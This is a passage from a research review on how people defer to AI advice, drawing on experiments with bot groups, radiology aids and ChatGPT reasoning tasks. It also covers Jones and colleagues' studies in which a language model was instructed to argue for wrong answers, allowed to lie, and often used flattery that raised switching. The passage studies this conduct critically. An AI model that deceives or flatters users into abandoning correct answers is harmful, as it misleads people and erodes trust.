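Some of the movement may also be noise. A student who first chose "strongly agree" can only drift toward the middle, which is also toward bots that took the opposing side, so the drift would count as conformity. When the bots took a more extreme position than the student, drift toward the middle would count against conformity. Students in these two conditions did not differ significantly, so drift probably doesn't explain all of the movement. A group that answered twice without seeing any bots would have shown how much it explains.

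Most importantly, the researchers never asked the students for their opinions again in private, after the bots had gone, so we don't know whether the students had changed their minds. It is also unclear how much the label mattered to them. When the researchers later asked the students to describe "the others", about 90 per cent did not mention that they were bots, and some were unsure whether they were.

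### Accepting an opinion without being persuaded

Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, came closest to asking people directly whether they had given in. They had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents that the participants knew were AI. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. A single agent presented all the arguments, while agents in a group took turns presenting the same ones, so the number of arguments did not increase with group size.

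After each discussion, participants rated two statements about normative influence on a seven-point scale: that they had felt they had to agree, and that they had accepted the agents' opinion even though it had not persuaded them. The second statement is almost a definition of giving in, but the researchers reported only the average of the two ratings. The table shows this average alongside participants' answers to open questions.

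| Measure | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two ratings, when the agents disagreed with the participant | 2.94 | 3.85 | 3.75 |
| Mentioned feeling pressure to agree | 1 of 31 | 4 of 33 | 6 of 30 |
| Found the arguments accurate and convincing, when the agents disagreed | 10 of 31 | 9 of 33 | 11 of 30 |
| Described some change of opinion, when the agents disagreed | 18% | 29% | 37% |

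The average rating was significantly higher with three or five agents than with one, though it stayed below the scale's midpoint of 4. This average doesn't show how many people accepted an opinion without being persuaded. A participant who felt strong pressure to agree but never did could produce the same average as one who quietly gave in. A separate figure for the statement about acceptance would also be ambiguous, since people could reject it either because the agents had persuaded them or because they had accepted nothing.

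Another reason for doubt is that participants gave similar ratings when the agents already shared their view. Nobody can give in to agents who agree with them, so the ratings must partly reflect something else, perhaps a general sense that the conversation leaned one way. The paper prints the same two averages, one for a single agent and one for five, both for agents who agreed with the participant and for agents who disagreed, which looks like a copying error. Everyone discussed one topic with agents on their side and the other with agents against them, so the missing averages can be estimated from the averages for the two topics. They should be roughly 3.1 for one agent and 3.8 for five, and the ratings are similar whichever condition the printed figures belong to.

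The answers to open-ended questions give better evidence of pressure, though from few people. One participant said hearing that the other three all agreed "for a split second made me feel like an outsider". Another compared five agents to a high-school clique. Age may explain part of the result with five agents. That group averaged 32 years old, compared with 38 or 39 for the others, and its younger members tended to report more pressure.

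Song and colleagues also surveyed participants about the topics before and after the conversations, which gives a rough measure of their private views. On a six-point scale, participants moved an average of 0.51 points toward the agents' view when three agents disagreed with them, and 0.16 points away when one did. Three agents therefore seem to have changed some people's minds, at least for the moment. Five agents produced no significant shift compared with one, even though participants reported more pressure. The researchers suggest reactance as an explanation, but they did not measure it. With about 30 people in each group, the difference between three and five agents could also be due to chance. The researchers would also have needed to compare what each person told the agents with that person's survey answers to find people who had only given in.

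### What a dissenting AI changes

If people give in to a group because it is unanimous, a single dissenting AI should help them keep their own answers. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) examined this using predictions that had correct answers. Online participants in Japan judged from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a person would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Each participant judged 50 cases of one type, saw predictions and explanations from one, three or five AIs, and could then revise their answer. Each AI was right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for participants before they saw the advice.

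The number of AIs made no significant difference to how often people switched, but agreement among them did. The table shows how often participants with five AIs abandoned their first answer when the majority disagreed with it.

| Prediction | All five AIs agreed | Four agreed | Three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

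The difference between unanimity and a single dissenter was significant for reoffending and dating, but not for income. Tsuchiya and Baba concluded that one dissenting AI partly relieved the pressure to conform. However, they did not assign the dissent at random. The AIs were simple statistical models that disagreed on only some cases, and those cases may have differed in other ways, such as being harder to judge.

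People also had good reason to trust a unanimous panel. Suppose three AIs are each right 70 per cent of the time, a person is right 64 per cent of the time, and all their errors are independent. If the three AIs agree on a two-option question and the person disagrees, the AIs are right about 88 per cent of the time. The models in the experiment learned from the same data and probably shared some errors, so the true figure would have been lower, but switching could still be sensible. It also led people to give up correct answers. In income cases, people who started out right kept their answer only 21 per cent of the time when all three AIs were wrong, compared with 60 per cent when two were wrong.

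Little in the study suggests that people switched to escape discomfort. On a scale from 0 to 6, average ratings of how pressuring or pushy the AI felt ranged from 1.10 to 1.59, and they were not significantly higher with several AIs than with one. People became more confident in their answers after seeing unanimous advice, as we would expect if they were convinced, though these averages include cases where the AIs had agreed with them from the start. A few participants did describe pressure, including one who "felt I had to go along" when the AIs formed a majority. Giving the three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to switching, whereas a human voice did affect quiz answers in Schreuter and colleagues' experiment.

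An AI can also influence people by being persuaded itself. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) assigned 480 people to text conversations in which an AI agent urged them to eat more regular or balanced meals. In three of the four conditions, the agent also tried to persuade another AI, called Yuu. Yuu was sceptical at first, and was either persuaded in the third of five turns or never persuaded. Some participants had chatted with Yuu beforehand.

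Among people who had chatted with Yuu beforehand, those who saw it persuaded reported a change in attitude 0.63 points larger, on a five-point scale, than those who saw it stay sceptical. But neither group that saw Yuu persuaded changed significantly more than people who talked to the persuader alone, and the group that had not chatted with Yuu beforehand changed slightly less. The only significant difference from talking to the persuader alone was that a sceptical Yuu reduced attitude change. The study therefore gives better evidence that an unpersuaded AI helps people resist persuasion than that a persuaded one helps to persuade them.

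After the conversation, participants also rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at each turn, and these ratings jumped when Yuu agreed. But the researchers had first trained all participants to judge whether an AI had accepted persuasion, which may have drawn their attention to that moment. The researchers also did not ask whether anyone had agreed just to finish, which would have been easy to do because saying that one would like to eat better does not commit anyone to changing their meals.

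### From a group to a single chatbot

One chatbot can't outnumber its user, so the discomfort of being the odd one out should matter less in an ordinary chat. Consistent with this, only one of the 31 people who talked to a single agent in Song and colleagues' study mentioned pressure to agree. But Tsuchiya and Baba's participants still switched their answers in 33 to 54 per cent of disagreements with a single AI, depending on the type of prediction, and these rates did not differ significantly from those with three or five AIs. Most of that switching probably reflects trust in the advice, but the study did not measure what participants privately believed, so it can't confirm this.

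Evidence from groups applies more directly when a user consults several AI systems, or asks the same one repeatedly. Agreement among separate systems is informative to the extent that their errors are independent. Three windows running the same model may all repeat one error. In the example where AIs are right 70 per cent of the time and a person 64 per cent, three perfect copies that contradict the person are right only about 57 per cent of the time, the same as a single copy. A user who treats them as three independent sources will be convinced too easily, which is misplaced deference rather than giving in.

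These experiments provide much less evidence about the burden of a long dispute. The Dixit robots stayed silent during the test rounds, the Heidelberg bots only displayed their choices, and conversations with the agents that talked could end without anyone's agreement. Participants could keep their own answers with a click or a short reply, and no experiment made that harder for some people than for others.

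## Experiments with automated advice that does not argue back

A radiologist who disagrees with an image-reading program can record a different diagnosis without facing objections or having to give reasons. Much other automated advice works the same way, appearing as a label, a score or a short written suggestion. Experiments with such advice show how often people abandon correct answers when disagreeing is easy.

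### Asking before and after the advice

In the most informative of these experiments, participants answer a question alone, see the advice and then answer again, so the researcher knows which correct answers they abandoned. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed data of this kind from 283 people. Each participant predicted from the records of 15 university students whether each would graduate or drop out. After each prediction, they saw an AI's prediction and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

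When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9 per cent of the time. They switched in 48 per cent of the disagreements where the AI was right and in 34 per cent of those where it was wrong. The switches to a wrong answer were harmful because there were only two options, so the participant gave up a correct answer.

Harmful switches were much rarer as a share of all predictions, because the AI usually agreed with people or was right. The published figures imply that about 5 in 100 predictions were harmful switches and about 11 were helpful ones, and accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent. Few of the switches look accidental, because when the AI agreed with participants, they switched only 0.68 per cent of the time, although its agreement may have kept some of them from switching.

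Some participants saw only the AI's prediction. Others also saw which data had influenced it most, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. People who saw bar charts or text were more likely to switch, but the text did little to help people new to AI tell good advice from bad. They switched in 76.7 per cent of disagreements when the AI was right and in 73.3 per cent when it was wrong.

Participants who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to switch. The researchers estimated that the odds of switching fell by 18 per cent with each doubling of that time, and suggested that people grow attached to a choice they have thought through. They didn't assign anyone to think for longer, so some other difference between people or cases may explain the link. Greater accuracy doesn't seem to explain it, since first choices that took more than 20 seconds were right 64.6 per cent of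 the time, compared with 65.4 per cent for those that took less than two seconds. Longer deliberation may therefore lead people to keep wrong answers as well as right ones.

Many other experiments show the advice together with the question. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, but a reference tool displays 1934 when it asks a user for the date. A user who enters 1934 may have remembered 1932 but entered the tool's answer instead, may have had no idea, or may have already thought the date was 1934. Researchers can estimate how many correct answers the advice prevented by comparing people who see it with a group that doesn't. But the experiment can't show that anyone abandoned a correct belief, let alone that someone still held it while entering the wrong date.

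Asking people for a first answer has a drawback too, because it can make them yield less, as it did with Deutsch and Gerard's students. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues in which people who had to answer first were also less likely to agree with an AI system.

### Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgment. Mosier and Skitka described it in the 1990s, in research on automated aids such as those in aircraft cockpits. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, such as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because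 of a false fire warning. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them, such as when a pilot overlooks a fault that set off no alarm.

Medicine adopted similar aids early, and *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) dates computer-aided detection in mammography to the 1980s. In a more recent mammography experiment, readers made errors of omission when the AI missed a cancer. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71 to 39 per cent in those cases, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, published by the radiology news site AuntMinnie. They also looked less at the suspicious areas of those images. Many of them probably never formed a judgment that differed from the AI's, so they were not giving in to it.

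In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
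|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps do not measure harmful switches, because the radiologists rated each mammogram with the suggestion already available. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with unaided reading. The fall from about 80 to 20 per cent is a difference between two sets of mammograms, and it combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60 per cent of the mammograms correctly on their own, correct suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40.

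The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best. This is consistent with deference, since less skilled people have more reason to trust a system over their own judgment. However, junior radiologists may also worry more about being blamed for wrongly overruling the system, and their ratings do not distinguish between the two motives.

Rainey and colleagues did record first answers. They asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to judge whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. Participants then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced an AI, followed by the AI's verdict and its percentage confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. After seeing the verdict, students said it had changed their minds 32.7 per cent of the time, compared with 19.3 per cent for qualified radiographers. In another 27.0 per cent of cases, students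 said they had reconsidered but kept their answer. Because these replies describe what people thought as well as what they entered, they are modest evidence that people were convinced.

The researchers reported only the net change in accuracy, not how many correct answers people abandoned. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. These figures may understate how often people abandoned correct answers, because if ten people abandon a correct answer and five others correct a mistake, the number of correct answers falls by only five. The before-and-after comparison is also rough because participants first judged each image separately, then judged the whole examination after seeing the AI's verdict.

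Doctors trained in AI are also susceptible to wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with some serious errors inserted. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Patel reports in the newsletter *AI-Rx* that the errors affected three of the six cases and that mean diagnostic accuracy was 73.3 per cent in the group exposed to them, compared with 84.9 per cent in the other group.

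Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the doctors explain the gap. But both groups had AI, so the trial can't show how much worse the errors made doctors perform than they would have without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (2026), concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on medical AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. Larger trials have found benefits in detection tasks. In a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez describes, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

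### Reasoning problems with an optional chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Despite the name, this is closer to unreflective acceptance than to giving in, because people who do it treat the AI's answer as their own.

Participants solved seven problems that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong one to others, at random, with a short rationale each time.

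People with access to ChatGPT consulted it on just over half the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the problems right. Across all problems, including those on which they didn't consult ChatGPT, people with access got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 per cent when it was set to answer wrongly.

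The 79.8 per cent figure overstates ChatGPT's influence, because people tend to reach the same wrong answers unaided, and some who followed it would have made the mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better guide. Access to wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, and people looked at those answers on 52.8 per cent of the problems. If access affected accuracy only when people looked, every 100 consultations led to about 27 fewer correct answers, which is still a large effect. But Shaw and Nave did not record people's own answers before they saw ChatGPT's, so it is unclear whether people had already solved those problems or stopped working on them once they saw the wrong answer.

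In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per problem. If people were using ChatGPT only to save effort, the time limit might have made them rely on it more. They consulted it about as often as people without a limit (49.9 and 53.9 per cent of problems) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3 and 74.6 per cent). But consulting ChatGPT also takes time, which may have offset its appeal.

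The third experiment, with 450 people, tested payment and feedback together. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. After consulting ChatGPT, they rejected 42.3 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent for participants who received neither payment nor feedback. On problems where ChatGPT was set to be wrong, their accuracy was 45.5 per cent, compared with 30.7 per cent for the group without payment or feedback.

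However, payment and feedback improved accuracy even more on a problem participants had to solve without ChatGPT, from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent. Accuracy with a faulty ChatGPT was therefore about 19 points lower than accuracy without ChatGPT when people got payment and feedback, and about 12 points lower when they didn't. People may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they were solving more of the problems themselves. Feedback could also have shown them that ChatGPT made mistakes, which would reduce deference. Everyone who got the payment also got the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

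People were more confident with access to ChatGPT, even though about half its answers were wrong. In the first experiment, people with access rated their confidence at 77.0 per cent on average, compared with 65.3 per cent for those working alone. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately and were about as confident when ChatGPT was set to give wrong answers as when it was set to give right ones.

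### When people stop saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people would still decline to answer a question when an AI suggested an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Stronger models got many of them right, so the results don't indicate how often AI misleads people in daily life.

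In the first experiment, people without AI withheld an answer 36 per cent of the time, while those who could ask for AI advice withheld one 6 per cent of the time. The last three experiments also varied payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither earned nor lost anything for withholding an answer.

| Outcome and experiment | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
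|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld an answer: optional advice | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Withheld an answer: optional advice, with reminders of the payment | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Withheld an answer: advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Answered correctly: optional advice | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Answered correctly: optional advice, with reminders of the payment | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
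| Answered correctly: advice shown automatically | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment made people with AI more accurate in all three experiments, but they never matched people without AI. It also made them ask for advice somewhat less often. In the experiment with payment reminders, they asked on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 when unpaid. They still lost money by following the AI. The averages in that experiment imply that paid participants with AI lost about 36 cents over six questions, while those without it lost about 3 cents.

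Only one of these experiments measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it among unpaid participants, and from 37.7 to 73.5 among paid ones.

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have displaced some correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues inferred that people had abandoned answers "they knew, or could have reached". These cases differ, because someone who asks the AI before thinking about the question has no answer to abandon. The researchers didn't record people's first answers, so they can't tell how many people gave up an answer and how many never formed one.

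### What payment and confidence suggest

People who give in should tend to report low confidence in the answer they state. Average confidence rose in both sets of experiments. This suggests that most people were convinced or accepted the advice without reflection, although an average could hide a minority who gave in.

People followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer was worth more, as in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments. This fits the explanation that people follow advice to save effort. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which found that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced errors of commission, in which people follow wrong automated advice. But people who give in without being convinced should also do so less when a correct answer pays more, so the effect of payment alone can't show whether people are saving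 effort or giving in.

Participants could ignore the AI and type a different answer without starting an argument, which is stronger evidence that they were not giving in. In the paid film quizzes, anyone who thought the AI's answer was less than 50 per cent likely to be right would also have done better, on average, by withholding an answer. Neither set of experiments shows people yielding to end a dispute, because there was none. A chatbot that answers objections could add that pressure, as well as new arguments.

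It is harder to tell whether people were convinced or accepted the advice without thinking it through. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, those who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, which suggests deference. Spillner and colleagues' participants took about twice as long over their final choice when the AI disagreed with them as when it agreed, so many had evidently noticed the conflict and given it at least some thought. But most did not read every explanation closely, since 87 per cent missed an instruction hidden in one of them as an attention test, though the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice on that question.

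### Plainly wrong advice on easy tasks

Many people in these experiments could not have been sure of the right answer, which may explain why they followed the advice. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, largely ruled out that explanation by using image-classification tasks that people could do perfectly without help. In four studies, 1,445 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, received recommendations from an AI. Some recommendations were plainly wrong, but substantial percentages of the workers still followed them. An earlier conference version, *Turning Off Your Better Judgement*, covered three studies with 1,085 people and reported that they followed wrong recommendations in 8.8 to 26.5 per cent of tasks.

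The advice seems to have influenced workers partly because it came from an AI. In their first report on this work, *What If an AI Told You That 2 + 2 Is 5?*, Liel and Zalmanson (2020) found that wrong recommendations were strongly persuasive when workers thought an AI had made them, even compared with recommendations presented as coming from a crowd.

The 2025 paper also offers the most direct evidence in this group of studies that some people give in. Liel and Zalmanson measured workers' discomfort at disagreeing with the AI, and this discomfort statistically accounted for part of their overreliance. They interpret it as normative pressure that arises because workplaces and society treat algorithms as legitimate authorities. If so, people can feel pressure to agree even when the system never replies. Slight discomfort could be enough to make a crowd worker give in, because the worker may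 gain little from getting one image right. Workers also followed wrong advice less when they thought their decisions had a high real-life impact, as would be expected if they were weighing slight discomfort against the value of a correct answer.

But inattention could produce the same result. Workers who think a decision matters are likely to look at the image more carefully, and those who copy the recommendation without looking have not given in, however easy the task is. The measure of discomfort is also ambiguous. Workers may feel uneasy because they suspect the AI has detected something they missed, which is a step towards deference, or because they expect a penalty for contradicting it. Measuring discomfort also cannot establish that it caused anyone to follow the advice, whereas varying it at random could.

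Asking workers privately afterwards to label the image again would not fully show which of them had given in to the recommendation. Those who had given in would label it correctly, but so would those who had not looked properly the first time. Asking for a label before showing the recommendation would help, because researchers would know whether a worker had recognized the right answer before stating the wrong one.

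## Experiments in which a chatbot argues against a correct answer

A chatbot, unlike a label or a score, can reply to every objection. Its replies may contain good reasons to switch answers, but they also prolong a dispute that the user may just want to end. Four experiments by Jones and colleagues help separate these two influences, because participants argued in a chat window but gave their final answers on a separate form.

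Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 per cent. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards. The correct answer is forwards. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" and answered those five again. The advisor was usually an OpenAI language model that had been told to argue for an assigned answer, true or false, and was allowed to lie. The researchers warned participants that the advisor might be wrong, but revealed its instructions only at the end.

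The first four discussions gave the advisor a track record. Depending on the condition, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth discussion it always argued against the participant's first answer.

### Answers people were unsure of

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each discussion. The fifth question was one they had felt least sure about, with average confidence of 21 per cent. After the chat, 79 per cent switched to the advisor's answer. The figure was 95 per cent when the advisor had always been right before, 80 per cent when it had been right half the time and 61 per cent when it had always been wrong. Students switched to false answers (82 per cent) about as often as to true ones (76 per cent).

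Some people this unsure would have switched anyway. Jones and colleagues assumed that people with no preference would switch half the time and that people who were certain would never switch, which gives a chance baseline of about 40 per cent. They did not measure this baseline, since they had no group that answered twice without an advisor.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. This time the advisor's record made no difference. Between 88 and 90 per cent of participants switched, whether the advisor had been right always, half the time or never.

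Neither experiment provides much evidence about giving in. In the cost model, slight awkwardness is enough to make an almost undecided person yield, but a slight argument is also enough to convince them. Participants in the first experiment rated the always-wrong advisor at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most of them had just followed its advice. This resembles giving in, but they gave the rating after the last round of feedback, and people with no real view of their own may follow a source they distrust because they have nothing better.

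### Answers people were sure of

The third experiment removed this problem. For each of its 420 students, the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average). The advisor argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was harmful. Half the students chatted with the advisor, and the others saw only a hint, a single message stating that the wrong answer was correct.

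Overall, 42 per cent of those who chatted abandoned their correct answer, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw the hint. The chance baseline was about 3 per cent. The researchers also randomly assigned students to receive feedback after each question or no feedback.

| Advisor's record on the first four questions | Switched after a chat | Switched after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
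| Always wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| Always right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

Two-thirds of the students in that group dropped an answer they were almost certain of, but they had good reason to doubt themselves. The researchers had picked the first four questions so that each student had been confidently wrong about two of them, and the feedback revealed this. A student in the first row of the table had therefore just seen the advisor get all four right while their own confident answers got only two. The questions were also tricky enough that, across the experiments, 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. Deferring to the advisor was therefore reasonable, even though it led to a mistake.

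The students without feedback had no such evidence, and many still switched. The difference between their two groups, 38 and 48 per cent, was not significant. They seem to have trusted the advisor from the start and had too little reason to stop.

The burden of arguing is unlikely to explain the effect of the advisor's record. Chatting with a discredited advisor takes about as much effort as chatting with a reliable one, yet with feedback the rate of switching fell from 67 to 21 per cent. People may find it less awkward to contradict an advisor that has just been wrong four times, but awkwardness would need to have a large effect to account for that drop.

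The gap between chats and hints is harder to interpret, because a chat adds both arguments and an opponent. On the earlier questions, among students without feedback who disagreed with the advisor, 81 per cent switched after a chat in which it argued for the right answer, and 48 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. With bare hints, 25 and 32 per cent switched. So students who could question the advisor were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone who only wanted the chat to end would have had little reason to hold out more often against false answers. But part of the difference may be because the chatbot sometimes abandoned a false position itself.

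### Did people switch to end the argument?

Leaving the dispute took participants very little effort. They could end a chat once the advisor had sent two messages, whether or not they agreed with it. Chats averaged about six messages, one exchange more than the minimum, and in the first experiment they lasted an average of 1.2 minutes. Participants then entered their final answer on a form much like the original survey, where choosing the advisor's answer saved no time. The cost model predicts little giving in under these conditions, so the high rates of switching probably have another explanation.

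Participants in longer chats were not more likely to switch to the chatbot's answer either. In the second experiment, each additional message was associated with about 15 per cent lower odds of switching, and the third and fourth experiments found no clear link. If persistence wore people down, we might expect more switching in longer chats. However, the experiments did not randomize chat length. People who were convinced at once had no reason to continue, so long chats would contain more of the stubborn participants, which could hide a real wearing-down effect. Most chats were also so short that few participants had time to become weary.

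Confidence gives stronger evidence. Someone who gave in should, if honest, report almost no confidence in the new answer. The published averages make it possible to work out roughly how confident the people who switched were. In the third experiment, counting chats and hints together:

- 29 per cent of participants switched on the fifth question.
- Average confidence in the final answer, whichever it was, was 81 per cent.
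- Confidence moved an average of 29 points toward the advisor's answer, on a scale where going from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other counts as 100 points.

Given a starting confidence of 95 per cent, these figures are consistent only if those who switched were, on average, about 76 per cent confident in their new answer and those who held out were about 83 per cent confident in their old one. The same calculation gives about 77 per cent for those who switched in the first experiment and 80 per cent for those who switched in the fourth. If everyone rated their confidence honestly, at most about a quarter of those who switched in any of these experiments can have given in, and even that would require everyone else who switched to be completely certain.

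The personality questionnaires from the first three experiments support the same conclusion. Scores on a set of items about choosing brands that others will approve of did not reliably predict who switched. After the researchers corrected for testing many traits at once, only need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking, predicted switching. People who scored higher on it switched less. Jones and colleagues suggest that people who scored lower may have been less willing to work through fluent, dense counterarguments. Those people would be avoiding effort, but they would also be accepting the argument without reflection, since people who don't work through an argument have not decided that it is wrong. Expertise in physics, logic or probability did not make people any less likely to switch.

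This evidence doesn't settle whether participants were convinced. A person who gave in might also have entered a high confidence rating to make their answers look consistent. Jones and colleagues don't report whether participants thought the advisor would see their final answers, and the same advisor returned for the next question and could refer to earlier chats. The form was therefore close to a private measure, but not clearly one. It also asked for a reason, which made disagreeing slightly more work, because someone who switched could repeat the advisor's argument while someone who held out had to supply their own.

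Those written reasons could be informative. "Its maths was right" would suggest persuasion, "it seems to know physics" would suggest deference, and "I couldn't be bothered to argue" would suggest giving in. The researchers coded the chats for 14 features but do not report coding the reasons this way.

They also paid nothing for correct answers, so participants had little to lose by giving an answer they doubted. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes two experiments in which people earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz while a human or a language model tried to steer them toward right or wrong ones. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded. According to Jones and colleagues, the models convinced people of both true and false statements more effectively than the humans did. Quiz takers who accepted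 a false answer just to avoid an argument would have lost money, so it is likelier that they were convinced. However, payment may also make people think harder, and Jones and colleagues mention the lack of payment in their own experiments as one possible reason why their effects were so large.

### Human advisors and flattery

If people yield to avoid another person's disapproval, they should find it harder to contradict a human advisor than a machine. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online, randomly assigned some to argue for one side, and gave them the same instructions as the model, which was now GPT-5. Everyone received feedback. The fifth question was again one on which participants had been confident, though only half of them had been right.

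Among people who had been right about the fifth question, 63 per cent gave up their answer after chatting with GPT-5, compared with 33 per cent after chatting with a person. A perfect record rather than a mixed one raised GPT-5's success rate on that question from 55 to 90 per cent. It made little difference for human advisors, whose rates were 51 per cent with a perfect record and 45 per cent with a mixed one.

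This is evidence against social pressure as the main cause, but the comparison is imperfect because many participants mistook a human advisor for an AI. Almost everyone who talked to GPT-5 recognized it as an AI, but 53 per cent of those who talked to a person also thought they had talked to an AI. Believing that the advisor was an AI made no significant difference to whether participants switched.

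The human advisors were also worse at arguing. They often knew little about the question, and in about half of the discussions they were assigned an answer other than their own first choice. When defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of discussions, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-5. One advisor claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. GPT-5 used calculations or mathematical reasoning in 59 per cent of its discussions, and the human advisors in 13 per cent.

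GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, with a median of 237 characters against 56. Both sides sent messages at about the same pace, so participants who talked to GPT-5 had more to read in the same time. But they read only about three messages of roughly 40 words each, or perhaps 120 words in all, which is hardly enough to overwhelm anyone. The longer messages probably helped because they had room for an explanation.

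Of the features the researchers coded, flattery was the most consistently linked to participants switching their answers. The odds of switching were about 1.5 times as high when a model complimented a participant's intelligence or reasoning. They were about 2.5 times as high when the compliment came in the model's first message, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the chat. Messages that validated the participant's view before correcting it, such as "I see why you'd think that, but...", were associated with less switching.

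Flattery could persuade people by making them like the chatbot, as in Kelman's identification, or by making it less embarrassing to change their minds. It could also be partly a result of agreement, since a model may compliment people who already seem to be changing their minds. The researchers did not vary flattery at random. Flattery was not essential, since GPT-5 persuaded most people on the same questions while using it in 8 per cent of chats, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5 in the earlier experiments.

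### Whether the change lasts

Jones and colleagues asked for final answers immediately after each chat, so participants may have gone back to their original view by the next day. Researchers studying conspiracy theories and politics have followed participants for longer. In most of these studies the chatbot did not argue against a correct answer, but asking participants again later should still reveal who had only given in.

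In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. A control group chatted with the model about a neutral subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Every conversation had three rounds, so participants could not shorten it by agreeing early.

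In the first study, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants rated their belief again after ten days and after two months, and these ratings did not differ significantly from those they gave right after the chat. About 14 per cent did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still be 12.7 points.

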